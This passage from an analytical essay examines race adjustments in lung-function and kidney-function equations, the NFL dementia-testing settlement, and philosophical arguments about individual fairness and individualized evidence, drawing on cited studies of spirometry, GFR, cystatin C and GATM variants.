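Findings like Burney and Hooper's helped persuade the medical societies to drop race. They suggest that a lower volume is as bad a sign in a Black patient as in a White one, and so is not a harmless difference. To show the limits of such evidence, Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a plainly flawed equation that predicts the same FEV1 for every person, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people who had smoked, had respiratory symptoms or had a diagnosed respiratory condition, they took pairs in which one person died within ten years and the other did not. The person who died had the lower z-score in 60 per cent of pairs under GLI-2012, 64 per cent under GLI-Global and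 79 per cent under the flawed equation.

The likely reason is age. Older people blow out less air and die sooner, so a score from an equation that ignores age partly reflects how old the person is. A healthy woman of 85 gets a very poor score, which predicts her death fairly well but doesn't mean that she has lung disease. For wheezing in the past year, all three equations scored about 60 per cent.

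Race could have a similar effect. Black Americans die younger for many reasons unrelated to their lungs, and a norm that gives them lower scores will reflect some of that risk. So even if a norm predicts death well, that doesn't show that it describes healthy lungs.

If outcomes cannot show which equations to use, someone has to make a judgment, and doctors and the public seem to disagree. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, in which 40 per cent preferred race-specific equations for spirometry and 28 per cent preferred race-averaged ones. In another survey, of 66 American lung specialists, 9 per cent recommended race-specific equations and 64 per cent preferred race-averaged ones.

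### One change, opposite effects

About 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 can produce a usable test result. Projections from national survey data suggest that replacing GLI-2012 with GLI-Global would change whether 12.5 million of them count as having impaired breathing. The table shows the net changes for several uses of the test. Non-obstructive impairment means low volumes without signs of blocked airways, and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) is a lasting obstruction of the airways.

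| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Too low for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe rating for work-related impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disability pay for veterans, per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

These figures are upper estimates in some respects, because most people who fall below the firefighting standard would never apply for the job. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the projections and expected a smaller effect. The two equations ranked people about equally well by their risk of symptoms, new disease and death, but jobs and pensions depend on specific cutoffs.

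The new norm lowers the scores of both a Black veteran and a Black applicant to the fire service, which may get the veteran a larger pension but keep the applicant from being hired. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, saw this problem in 1978, when it required a race adjustment in its cotton dust rules to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

An employer needs to know whether applicants can do the work, not how their lungs compare with those of healthy people of any race. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos. Black and White men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a standard level of exercise, which is a reason to judge applicants for physical jobs by their breathing capacity in litres or, better, by an exercise test. The study also found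 that healthy Black men had lower lung volumes than healthy White men, and its investigators proposed a race correction. They thought social and economic causes might be unimportant because other studies kept finding the same gap. This reasoning is weak because a lasting disadvantage would also produce a consistent gap.

Surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can safely lose part of a lung. They were less likely to recommend the operation for Black patients when they interpreted results with race-neutral equations. This could deny some patients a cure and spare others serious complications. In this case, researchers can test which equations work better, because surgeons use the score to predict how the operation will go. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao et al., 2025) cites evidence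 that race-adjusted equations predict complications after surgery no better than race-neutral ones.

### Compensation and the NFL settlement

Compensation is meant to make up for a loss, so the ideal comparison is with the same person before the injury. If no earlier test exists, a group norm has to substitute for one. The best argument for a race-specific norm is that if Black workers' lungs were already smaller before they were exposed to asbestos, for whatever reason, using the White norm would attribute to asbestos a difference it did not cause.

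Khazanchi and colleagues recount that in Baltimore in the 1990s, the company Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers out of an asbestos lawsuit by arguing that they did not meet the criteria for impairment in Black people. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. A group average is weak evidence of how well one worker's lungs used to function. Under race-specific criteria, a Black man who started with an FEV1 of 4.5 litres must lose more lung function than a White man who started at the same level before he counts as impaired.

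The same thing happened with tests of memory and thinking in the National Football League (NFL), which had agreed to pay retired players with dementia in a settlement worth $1 billion. PBS's *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias* (2022) explains that the scoring assumed Black people start from a lower level, which made it harder for Black players to show a decline. Suppose the norm is 100 for White players and 92 for Black players, and a player qualifies if he scores more than 15 points below his norm. If a White player and a Black player both scored 100 before their careers and score 80 now, only the White player qualifies, because he has to score below 85 and the Black player has to score below 77.

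Neurologists developed the norms in the 1990s as a crude way to allow for a patient's socioeconomic background, according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*. Such an allowance can protect a person with little schooling from a false diagnosis of dementia in a memory clinic, but in the settlement it kept the league from having to pay. Race was also a particularly poor proxy here because professional football players are a highly selected group, so the average for Black people in general reveals little about how a given player would have scored before his injuries.

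Critics told the Associated Press that the scoring may have kept hundreds of Black players with dementia from awards averaging $500,000 or more. In March 2022 a judge approved a plan that let Black players whose claims had failed ask for a new test or a new score. CBS News' *U.S. District Judge Approves Fix To Stem Racial Bias* reported that the plan could cost the league $100 million or more.

Workers' compensation has been slower to change. Most American states refer to the American Medical Association's guides for rating impairment, and in July 2025 the latest edition still recommended race-based equations for lung function. The panel in charge had adopted a race-neutral proposal a year earlier but had not yet added it to the text. Khazanchi and colleagues, three of whom wrote that proposal, doubt that a better norm is enough. They found little evidence that spirometry measures ability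 to work. In early studies, its predictions of exercise capacity differed from the measured capacity by as much as 150 per cent.

### Are the newly abnormal patients ill?

The main objection to a shared norm is that it may label healthy people as ill. The earlier example of a six-foot man of 40 shows the size of the problem, if we assume that healthy men of each race vary around their group's average by 13 per cent. Separate norms would class 5 per cent of healthy men in each group as abnormal. A shared norm set 62 per cent of the way from the Black average to the White one, with the same percentage spread, would class about 15 per cent of healthy Black men and about 2 per cent of healthy White men as abnormal. GLI-Global has wider limits, which lowers both figures but does not make them equal.

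Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, warn that using the White norm for everyone could classify almost 40 per cent of African American adults as having reduced lung function. They expect that many of these people have no respiratory disease, and that some would get unnecessary treatment or lose access to surgery and jobs. But they also think the low results may reflect harmful conditions earlier in life. In these calculations, "healthy" means only that a person has never smoked and has no symptoms, so some of the people counted as wrongly labelled by a shared norm may have real damage.

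Vyas and colleagues tried to find out whether the patients newly classed as abnormal were ill. They reasoned that, if so, these patients' lungs should decline faster than those of healthy patients. Of 988 Black patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who had repeated tests, 110 had an FEV1 that was normal under GLI-2012 but abnormal under GLI-Global. Their FEV1 fell by 2.1 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent among patients who were normal under both equations and 1.9 per cent among those abnormal under both. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new labels are accurate.

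The data are too weak for that conclusion. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 110 patients runs from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent a year. FVC fell no faster in Black patients with newly abnormal results than in those with normal results. Among White patients, it fell more slowly in those with abnormal results under both equations than in those with normal results under both, so the speed of decline did not reliably identify the sick. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or stopped coming for tests.

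A doctor may sometimes need the lower norm even if the patients newly classed as abnormal do have damaged lungs. *Geographical variation in lung function*, a study across many countries, accepts that separate standards disguise real disadvantages, but argues that doctors must still take local averages into account to distinguish a specific lung disease from the general disadvantage of a population. In a town where most people grew up breathing smoke, a global norm would mark many residents as impaired, which is useful for whoever is responsible for air quality. But a doctor trying to find the resident who also has a scarring lung disease and needs treatment for it would do better to compare each patient with their neighbours.

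## Does treating similar people similarly rule out using group membership?

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness as giving similar treatment to any two people who are similar for the task at hand. The definition leaves open who counts as similar, and the dispute is about how to decide that. The requirement can look like a ban on group labels, because two patients who differ only in race seem about as similar as two people can be. But a doctor still has to decide whether they are similar for the task.

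### The definition and its metric

A metric is a rule that gives a distance for every pair of people. Let *d*(x, y) be the distance between x and y for some task, running from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. Let *M*(x) be the decision for x, which may involve chance. Individual fairness requires, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

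where D is the distance between the two people's outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, who are 0.01 apart. If one has a 90 per cent chance of admission and the other 70 per cent, D is 0.2 and the college has broken the rule.

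The definition involves chance because a firm cut-off treats nearly identical people differently. Suppose the distance between two kidney patients is the difference in their GFR divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1. Patients with a GFR of 59 and 61 are then 0.2 apart, but a clinic that refers everyone below 60 refers only the first. The clinic could comply with the definition by drawing lots, with the chance of referral falling steadily from 100 per cent at a GFR of 55 to zero at 65. The two patients' chances would then be 60 and 40 per cent. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, note that when people vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rule that complies without a lottery gives everybody the same answer. Since clinics don't draw lots for referrals, the definition suits scores better than decisions.

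Dwork and colleagues do not supply the metric. Ideally it reflects the truth about who is similar or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They want it to be public, and imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The decision-maker can then pursue its own goals within the limits the metric sets.

The similarity metric can use group membership, and Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which ignoring it causes errors. In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. A company that looks for talent by recruiting from finance, without regard to group, may hire the same share of each group but choose the less talented people from the first. To treat equally talented people alike, the company has to interpret the same degree differently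 depending on the applicant's group.

The metric also limits how much the results for two groups can differ. Suppose we pair each member of one group with a member of another, equally large group so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Dwork and colleagues prove that this average is the largest gap the definition allows between the groups' shares of favourable decisions. An average of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and an average of 0.9 allows a gap of up to 90.

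### Equal creatinine or equal kidney function

The argument over the race coefficient is largely an argument about a metric, although neither side puts it that way. Take three imaginary men, all aged 50:

| | Creatinine | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, Black | 1.50 | 62 | 56 |
| David, White | 1.50 | 53 | 56 |
| Erik, White | 1.33 | 62 | 65 |

If patients are alike when they have the same creatinine, age and sex, then Carl's match is David, and only the 2021 equation treats them alike. If patients are alike when they have the same expected GFR, and the 2009 equation estimates it correctly, then Carl's match is Erik. In that case the 2021 equation gives different estimates for two men whose kidneys should work equally well, and puts only Carl below the diagnostic limit of 60.

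Williams defends the second kind of likeness. His argument has five steps:

1. Patients with the same GFR should get the same diagnosis and treatment.
2. Creatinine is evidence of GFR, not the same thing.
3. Black Americans have a higher measured GFR, on average, than other Americans with the same creatinine, age and sex.
4. Equal treatment at equal creatinine therefore means diagnosing Black patients at a higher GFR than everyone else.
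5. So the estimate should take race into account.

The last step also requires the premise that a laboratory may use any variable that improves the estimate, which Williams accepts. He points out that statistics does not require a predictor to be biological and gives no reason to allow age and sex but not race. This is correct, but his opponents' objection is mainly moral.

Williams found 50 papers that called for dropping race, and he sorts their objections into twelve. One is that the coefficient denies Black patients care for which they would otherwise qualify. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

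1. Carl and David present the same clinical evidence.
2. Race is a social category, with no established physiological link to creatinine.
3. Such a category is no reason to give two patients different diagnoses.
4. So the coefficient wrongs Carl by withholding a diagnosis that David gets.

The third step is doubtful, because a social category can carry information about the body, for instance through diet or work. And no one treats equal creatinine as enough to make two patients similar, since a man and a woman with the same level get different GFR estimates. The critics therefore need a reason to accept sex and reject race. Their best reasons are that the mechanism is uncertain and that the race coefficient fails in other countries. But these are reasons to doubt that Carl's expected GFR differs from David's, so critics who give them concede that expected GFR is the relevant similarity.

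Other critics reject both kinds of likeness. They argue that because Black Americans develop kidney failure far more often, a metric based on the need for care might match Carl with a White man who has a lower GFR. This argument also relies on race, but in the opposite direction. Williams replies that the excess risk is largely genetic and falls mainly on the 13 per cent of Black Americans who carry two high-risk copies of one gene. If he is right, race is a poor guide to this risk for the other 87 per cent.

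Expected GFR seems the better standard when estimating GFR, but a patient's expected GFR depends on whose data we use. A coefficient of about 1.11 fits the 2021 validation sample better. With that coefficient, Carl's expected GFR is 59 instead of 62, and his match is a White man with a creatinine of 1.38. A new dataset can change both who is similar to Carl and whether he counts as ill.

### Is similar treatment enough?

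Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, because unfair decisions can satisfy it. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly. So does a court whose software raises every defendant's risk score for no reason, or a laboratory that subtracts 20 from every patient's GFR. One reply is that these decisions are wrong but not unfair. Ben-David and colleagues hold a similar view, that a decision about one person can be mistaken but becomes a matter of fairness only in comparison with how others are treated. Fleisher answers that if a rejected applicant called the college unfair, nobody would be tempted to correct them. A check for similar treatment will miss these errors whether or not they count as unfair.

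His next objection is that the metric can inherit people's biases. Some researchers ask people to judge which cases are similar and train a metric on the answers. A large enough panel would average out the judges' random mistakes, but not the biases they share. If most doctors on a panel underrate pain in women, for example, a bigger panel will reproduce that bias more precisely.

The objection most relevant to the kidney dispute is that the definition is circular. Fleisher compares two universities whose software has learned from past admissions. The first university's software favours White applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and less access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar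 to a White applicant with 1400. For each university, we can write down a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. We can condemn the first and accept the second only if we already know which differences are fair to count. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

Fleisher also doubts that a metric always exists. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteers for a charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and raises her score from 1300 to 1320. The committee prefers Claire with the higher score to Claire with the lower one, but still cannot choose between her and Bridget. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal, then Claire's distance from the ideal has both fallen and stayed the same, which no metric allows.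 The argument assumes that the committee's indecision comes from the values themselves. If its members don't know who is better, a metric may exist that nobody has found. The problem doesn't arise for GFR estimates, because GFR is a single quantity, but it may arise in choosing who gets a scarce kidney.

Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one test among several, because group statistics can reveal biases hidden in a similarity metric. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, likewise argues that individual and group fairness are not fundamentally opposed. Individual fairness also has a practical advantage, which Ben-David and colleagues make central to it. Comparing two people is enough to prove a violation, though not to prove unequal error rates between groups. For example, a rejected applicant can point to a friend who got in with lower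 grades.

### The right to be judged as an individual

Some critics call the race coefficient an ecological fallacy, meaning an inference about one person from data on a group. Williams replies that researchers fitted the coefficient to measurements of individual people. That answers the statistical objection, but Carl's estimate still goes up because of what researchers found in other Black patients. He might say he has a right to be judged on evidence about himself.

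Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, examines why such a complaint seems reasonable. In one example, a cab swerves at Mrs Smith late at night and causes her to crash. She couldn't see its colour, but 60 per cent of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 60 per cent. A civil court needs only to find her claim more probable than not, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Thomson expects the same unease about convicting Tice of murder in a case where he fired 95 pellets at a man, Simonson independently fired 5, and one pellet killed the man, even though the probability that it was Tice's is 95 per cent.

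Thomson suggests that the evidence in these cases seems inadequate to people because it lacks a causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the testimony. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection with this accident. She accepts that individualized evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, can be less reliable than statistics. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her further reason for wanting individualized evidence is that a correct verdict should not be just luck. She also allows that a statistic can be individualized evidence. If a company's workforce differs widely in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the imbalance and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

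Creatinine is individualized evidence by Thomson's test, because failing kidneys raise it. Sex arguably passes too, since hormones affect how much muscle a person builds. Race passes only if something connects the label with this patient's creatinine, and whether anything does is disputed. But Thomson's cases are about blame. A clinic that offers bowel cancer screening to everyone over 50 relies on a statistic about age and wrongs nobody. The demand for individualized evidence is strongest when a mistake punishes someone and much weaker when it leads to another blood test.

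The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objects that all judgment relies on generalization. We believe the witness because other people with normal eyesight usually get colours right. A doctor can infer something about Carl's kidneys from his creatinine level only because creatinine was related to kidney function in earlier patients. If Carl had a right not to be judged using other people's data, every medical test would violate it.

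So the right to be treated as an individual must be narrower than it sounds. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, a laboratory may use Carl's race, but it doesn't treat him as an individual if it ignores a record it has of his muscle mass.

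Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for autonomy and agrees that it does not forbid generalizing. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he argues that we must take due account of what people's self-defining choices tell us about them. He concludes that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect sometimes requires them. Suppose a Black pupil joins a school debating club that has always shunned Black pupils. Her choice shows more determination than the same choice by a White pupil, and a university that ignores race will miss this. Eidelson's account helps Carl less, because most of what determines a person's creatinine is not a self-defining choice, so a laboratory that raises his estimate because of his race does not overlook any such choice.

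### One person, many groups

Using all the relevant information is hard because everyone belongs to many groups, and different groups can give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Some early readers of Thomson raised it about the cabs, since there might have been more green ones in the part of town where Mrs Smith crashed. Suppose 60 of the town's 100 cabs are red, but only 5 of the 20 cabs south of the railway, where the accident happened, are red. The probability that a red cab caused the accident is 60 per cent based on the whole town and 25 per cent based on the south alone. Thomson thinks the objection is mistaken, and asks readers who accept it to imagine that the mix of cabs was the same in both areas.

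Doctors have to deal with this difficulty. Suppose Carl was born in Congo, grew up in Paris and now lives in Chicago. With the coefficient for Black Americans, his estimated GFR is 62. The study of Black Europeans implied a coefficient of about 1.10, which gives him 59. In Congo the equation worked better with no coefficient, which gives him 53. Carl belongs to all three groups, but his estimate is above the limit of 60 only with the coefficient for Black Americans.

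Williams attributes such differences to build. He cites an average fat-free mass of 58.6 kilograms for Black people in the United States, compared with 49.2 in Jamaica, 47.5 in Ghana and 46.8 in South Africa. This is a reasonable defence of using the coefficient for Americans, but it also implies that "Black" is only a rough guide to build in one country and was never the right reference class.

Using the narrowest group that fits the patient does not solve this problem, because narrower groups have fewer members and their averages are less certain. For example, nobody has measured GFR in a large sample of Congolese-born Parisians in Chicago. The narrowest possible group contains only Carl, which leaves only a measurement of his own kidneys to go on. Carl has no single expected GFR until someone decides which facts to take into account. A metric based on expected GFR depends on the same decision,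 so we cannot use it to decide whether race should be one of those facts.

### Objections specific to race

Someone could accept all this, allow age and sex, and still reject race. One reason is that a racial label is all or nothing, while ancestry varies by degree. Williams cites a study of African Americans in which creatinine was about 1 per cent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of African ancestry. The 2009 equation replaces this gradual increase with a single jump of 15.9 per cent in estimated GFR. Two men with almost the same ancestry can get very different estimates because they tick different boxes. If people who differ only slightly in ancestry count as similar, this violates individual fairness.

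Williams answers that in the 2020 census only 1.8 per cent of Americans described themselves as Black in combination with another race. He adds that in transplant records, the race staff perceived matched the patient's own answer for 98.6 per cent of Black patients. But 1.8 per cent is about six million people, and agreement about who is Black does not show that the full coefficient fits every Black person.

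If a similarity metric uses group labels, then whenever the official categories change, some people count as more similar to some patients and less similar to others, even though nothing about their bodies has changed.

The remaining objection, made by many of the papers in Williams's review, is that the coefficient spreads a false belief that Black people's bodies or kidneys are different by nature. Williams replies that it implies only higher average creatinine in Black people, not better kidneys. He is right about the equation, but a patient who gets a laboratory report with a separate result for African Americans sees the label without the reasoning behind it. Individual fairness cannot account for this harm because it compares only how people are treated, and the harm could occur even if every estimate were accurate.

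### What people say in surveys

Most patients do not object to race in medical calculators, which suggests that the message does not offend most of them. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. When asked about an imaginary calculator for cancer risk, 75.3 per cent were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor and about 13 per cent were uncomfortable. The share who were comfortable rose to 87.9 per cent if a clinician explained the reason for using it. Only 12.8 per cent agreed that race and ethnicity should never be used in clinical decisions. The findings were consistent among people who had experienced racism in health care.

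More respondents objected to the categories. Between 22 and 43 per cent, depending on the calculator, disagreed that the existing categories represented them well.

The respondents were volunteers on an online survey site, with a median age of 32 and roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, so the percentages do not represent the public of any country. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a nationally representative survey of 1,750 American adults, in which 79.8 per cent wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1 per cent wanted race left out. Some people may have chosen the first answer because "all available information" sounds like good medicine, but about four times as many chose it as chose the second.

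People may accept a label as an input but dislike the results, or dislike the input but accept the results. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) asked 83 people to rate a tool that American transplant surgeons use when they are offered a kidney. It predicts how long the patient would wait for another offer and how likely they are to die first. Participants judged the tool fair by race and gender but unfair by age, which is the only demographic input to the prediction of death. They were rating the predictions, and older patients tend to have a higher risk of death, so they may not have objected to age as an input. Only 6 per cent of the participants were over 60.

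None of these surveys included a question about which patients count as similar, so they cannot provide the agreed metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind. They are still relevant to choosing a substitute for race. In the survey of 43 countries, only 47.1 per cent of respondents were comfortable with postal codes as a predictor and about a third were uncomfortable, so developers who replace race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation may find that patients like the substitute less.

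## Can a direct measurement replace the group label?

A group label in an equation is usually a proxy for something nobody measured. In the kidney equation, race stands in for whatever raises creatinine levels in Black Americans above those of other Americans with the same GFR. A laboratory that could measure the cause directly would not need to know the patient's race.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, looked for a replacement for race in 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. They had each person's measured GFR and data on DNA, body composition, urine and cystatin C. They fitted equations to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest, about 150 of whom were Black. The table gives the results for these Black participants. P10 is the percentage of estimates within 10 per cent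 of the measured value, a stricter measure than P30.

| Age, sex and... | Bias | P10 |
|---|---|---|
| creatinine | 4.0 | 31% |
| creatinine and race | 1.1 | 42% |
| creatinine and African ancestry | 1.3 | 42% |
| cystatin C | 0.3 | 41% |

Genetic ancestry did as well as race, but in this sample the two were almost the same variable. The median share of African ancestry was 82.6 per cent among Black participants and 0.2 per cent among the others. Hsu and colleagues therefore caution that the link with ancestry may reflect social or economic factors that correlate with race.

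Ancestry has the advantage of varying by degree. Creatinine was 1.3 per cent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of African ancestry, so a patient with one Black and one White parent would get roughly half the usual adjustment. For most Black Americans, using ancestry instead of race would make little difference. The middle half of the Black participants had between 74.5 and 88.3 per cent African ancestry, and expected creatinine varies by less than 2 per cent across that range. Every patient would also need a DNA test, with its cost and loss of privacy, and a model could still infer race from the results.

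### Why measuring muscle did not work

If the race coefficient stands in for muscle, adding a measure of muscle should shrink it. In this sample, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8 per cent higher than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Adjusting for fat-free mass, which Hsu and colleagues estimated by passing a weak current through the body, lowered the difference only to 12.4 per cent, and adjusting instead for the creatinine in a day's urine lowered it to 10.7 per cent. With the best combination of measurements, a difference of 8.7 per cent remained.

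It is tempting to conclude that production of creatinine explains only a third of the difference. But the urine result should make us suspicious of the measurements. Nearly all creatinine leaves the body through the kidneys, which filter most of it and secrete a little more directly into the urine. So when the blood level is steady,

GFR × creatinine in blood = creatinine in urine − creatinine secreted

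Two people with the same blood creatinine, urinary creatinine and creatinine secretion must have the same GFR, whatever their race. Hsu and colleagues found no racial difference in secretion, though they calculated secretion from the same urine samples. A perfect urine measurement should therefore have removed most of the race coefficient.

The actual measurements of urinary creatinine often gave badly wrong estimates of GFR. Participants had to collect all their urine for 24 hours, and the researchers measured GFR on a different day. GFR calculated from urinary creatinine averaged 1.13 times the measured value, but this ratio had a standard deviation of 0.46.

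Noise of this kind keeps a group label informative. Suppose muscle explains the whole racial difference, but only 70 per cent of the variation in measured muscle within each group is real and the rest is error. Adjusting for measured muscle would then remove only 70 per cent of the race coefficient. If only a third of the variation were real, two thirds of the coefficient would remain, about as much as remained here. The remaining 8.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence that something besides muscle contributes to the difference. Even so, measurements more elaborate than most clinics can offer were not good enough to replace race.

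### Cystatin C

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter out. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. After adjusting for age, sex and measured GFR, Hsu and colleagues found that cystatin C levels differed by 0.03 per cent between Black and non-Black participants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.1 to 2.1. Adding race or ancestry to the cystatin C equation did not meaningfully improve it. They had therefore found a marker that didn't depend on race, although they still had no way to measure what race stood for.

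CKD-EPI's validation data support this. Its equation with cystatin C alone had a bias of −0.1 for Black participants and 0.7 for the others, a differential bias of −0.8, compared with 7.6 for creatinine without race. However, P30 was only 84.6 per cent for Black participants and 88.9 per cent for the others. Using both markers raised P30 above 90 per cent in both groups, because each marker's errors partly cancel the other's. It also raised the differential bias to 3.0.

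The exponents in the equations explain most of the reduction in the gap between groups when cystatin C is added to creatinine. For creatinine above the normal level, the exponent is −1.200 in the creatinine-only equation and −0.544 in the combined equation, so creatinine has about 45 per cent as much influence there. Reducing the gap of 7.6 in the same proportion gives 3.4, close to the 3.0 that CKD-EPI observed. A laboratory must therefore choose between cystatin C alone, which gives the smallest gap between groups, and both markers, which give the best accuracy for individual patients.

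Obesity, inflammation, thyroid disease and steroid drugs can all change cystatin C levels without any change in GFR. The test also costs more than creatinine and is less widely available. Cystatin C has had an international standard since 2010, according to researchers quoted by AJMC, a journal on managed care, but Hsu and colleagues still listed calibration among the problems to solve. Their participants were volunteers with kidney disease, so the results may not carry over to people with healthy kidneys or to other countries.

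Pottel, Björk and colleagues (2023) matched 577 Black patients in a Paris hospital with 577 White patients of the same sex and similar age, build and measured GFR. The Black patients had higher creatinine but similar cystatin C. The researchers then built a cystatin C equation from European data and applied it to 508 people in Congo and Ivory Coast, where it overestimated GFR by a median of only 1.7. In Paris, its differential bias between Black and White patients was −2.2, compared with 8.3 for the American creatinine equation without race.

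The choice of equation can still matter more than race. Among 1,093 White patients in Minnesota, CKD-EPI's cystatin C equation overestimated GFR by 12.1, while the European equation overestimated it by 4.3 using the same blood samples.

### Why sex stays in the equation

Nobody on the task force proposed removing sex along with race, although sex is also a proxy for muscle. One reason is that sex makes a larger difference. Coşkun, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized and Population-Based Reference Intervals for 48 Common Clinical Chemistry and Hematology*, found that creatinine ranged from 0.70 to 1.22 milligrams per decilitre in healthy men and from 0.53 to 0.87 in healthy women. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2, the 2021 equation gives an estimate of 74 for a man and 55 for a woman. The man's estimate is about 34 per cent higher, whereas the race coefficient was 15.9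 per cent.

If CKD-EPI refitted the equation without sex to equal numbers of men and women, both patients would get about 64. The woman's result would no longer be a sign of kidney disease, and the man would look sicker than he is. The link between sex and muscle is also much better established than the link between race and muscle, since men have more muscle than women on average in every population. But sex is still only a rough guide to an individual's muscle. A transgender man who takes testosterone gains muscle, and entering either sex could give the wrong estimate for him.

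With cystatin C, sex matters much less. The equation of Pottel and colleagues divides the patient's result by Q, the typical level in people without known kidney disease:

eGFR = 107.3 / (cystatin C / Q)^α × 0.990^(age − 40)

The age term applies only after 40, and α is 0.322 if the patient's level is below Q and 1.132 otherwise. The researchers used the records of 227,643 patients at a Swedish hospital, excluding its kidney department, and found a Q of 0.86 milligrams per litre for men under 50 and 0.79 for women. They then replaced both values with 0.83 and report that this made no meaningful difference to the equation's accuracy.

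That doesn't show that the sexes are alike. For a patient whose level is above Q, changing Q from 0.79 to 0.86 raises the estimate by 10 per cent, so the shared value raises women's estimates by about 6 per cent and lowers men's by about 4 per cent. The Swedish figures could exaggerate the difference, because the hospital had not measured these patients' GFR and the men's kidneys may have been slightly worse. But CKD-EPI fitted its cystatin C equation to measured GFR and still found a difference, of 7 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a label can be dropped, as P30 showed for race. The better argument for dropping sex here is that a wrong entry in the sex field now does less harm, although dropping it introduces a small bias between men and women.

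### A gene that raises creatinine

For decades nobody could explain why Black Americans had higher creatinine, and the American kidney institute NIDDK still writes of "unknown reasons". Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) found part of the answer in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene are associated with elevated serum*. They studied 18,979 Americans with mixed African and European ancestry and no diagnosis of kidney disease, and searched the genome for variants associated with higher creatinine. The strongest signal was at GATM, the gene for an enzyme that the body needs to make creatine, which muscle then turns into creatinine.

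The leading variant has a frequency of 41 per cent in people of African ancestry and 0.1 per cent in people of European ancestry. Variants in this region are also associated with higher activity of the gene, which suggests that the variant may lead to more enzyme, then more creatine and more creatinine. None of these steps involves the kidneys' ability to filter. A webinar notice from the testing company Metabolon describes work by another team that reached the same conclusion, but it gives no data.

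Sharma and colleagues then combined ten variants into a score. Once they adjusted for it, African ancestry was no longer a statistically significant predictor of creatinine. They conclude that the variants explain why people with African ancestry have higher creatinine.

This goes too far for GATM itself, because the leading variant's effect is too small to explain most of the racial difference in creatinine. Each copy raised creatinine by 0.07 standard deviations. In the healthy men whom Coşkun and colleagues tested, one standard deviation was about 0.13 milligrams per decilitre, so a copy would add roughly 0.01, or 1 per cent. Even if creatinine varied twice as much among the American participants, a copy would add only 2 per cent. People of African ancestry carry 0.8 copies on average, which would raise creatinine by less than 2 per cent. Hsu and colleagues found it 10.7 per cent higher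 in Black participants than in other participants with the same GFR.

Most of the explanation must therefore come from the rest of the score, where the evidence is weaker. Only three independent variants passed the usual genome-wide significance threshold, so at least seven of the score's ten variants had weaker support. Sharma and colleagues also used the same people to select the variants and to test the score, which tends to exaggerate how much a score explains. They took creatinine values from health records and had no measured GFR, so undiagnosed kidney disease could account for some of the difference.

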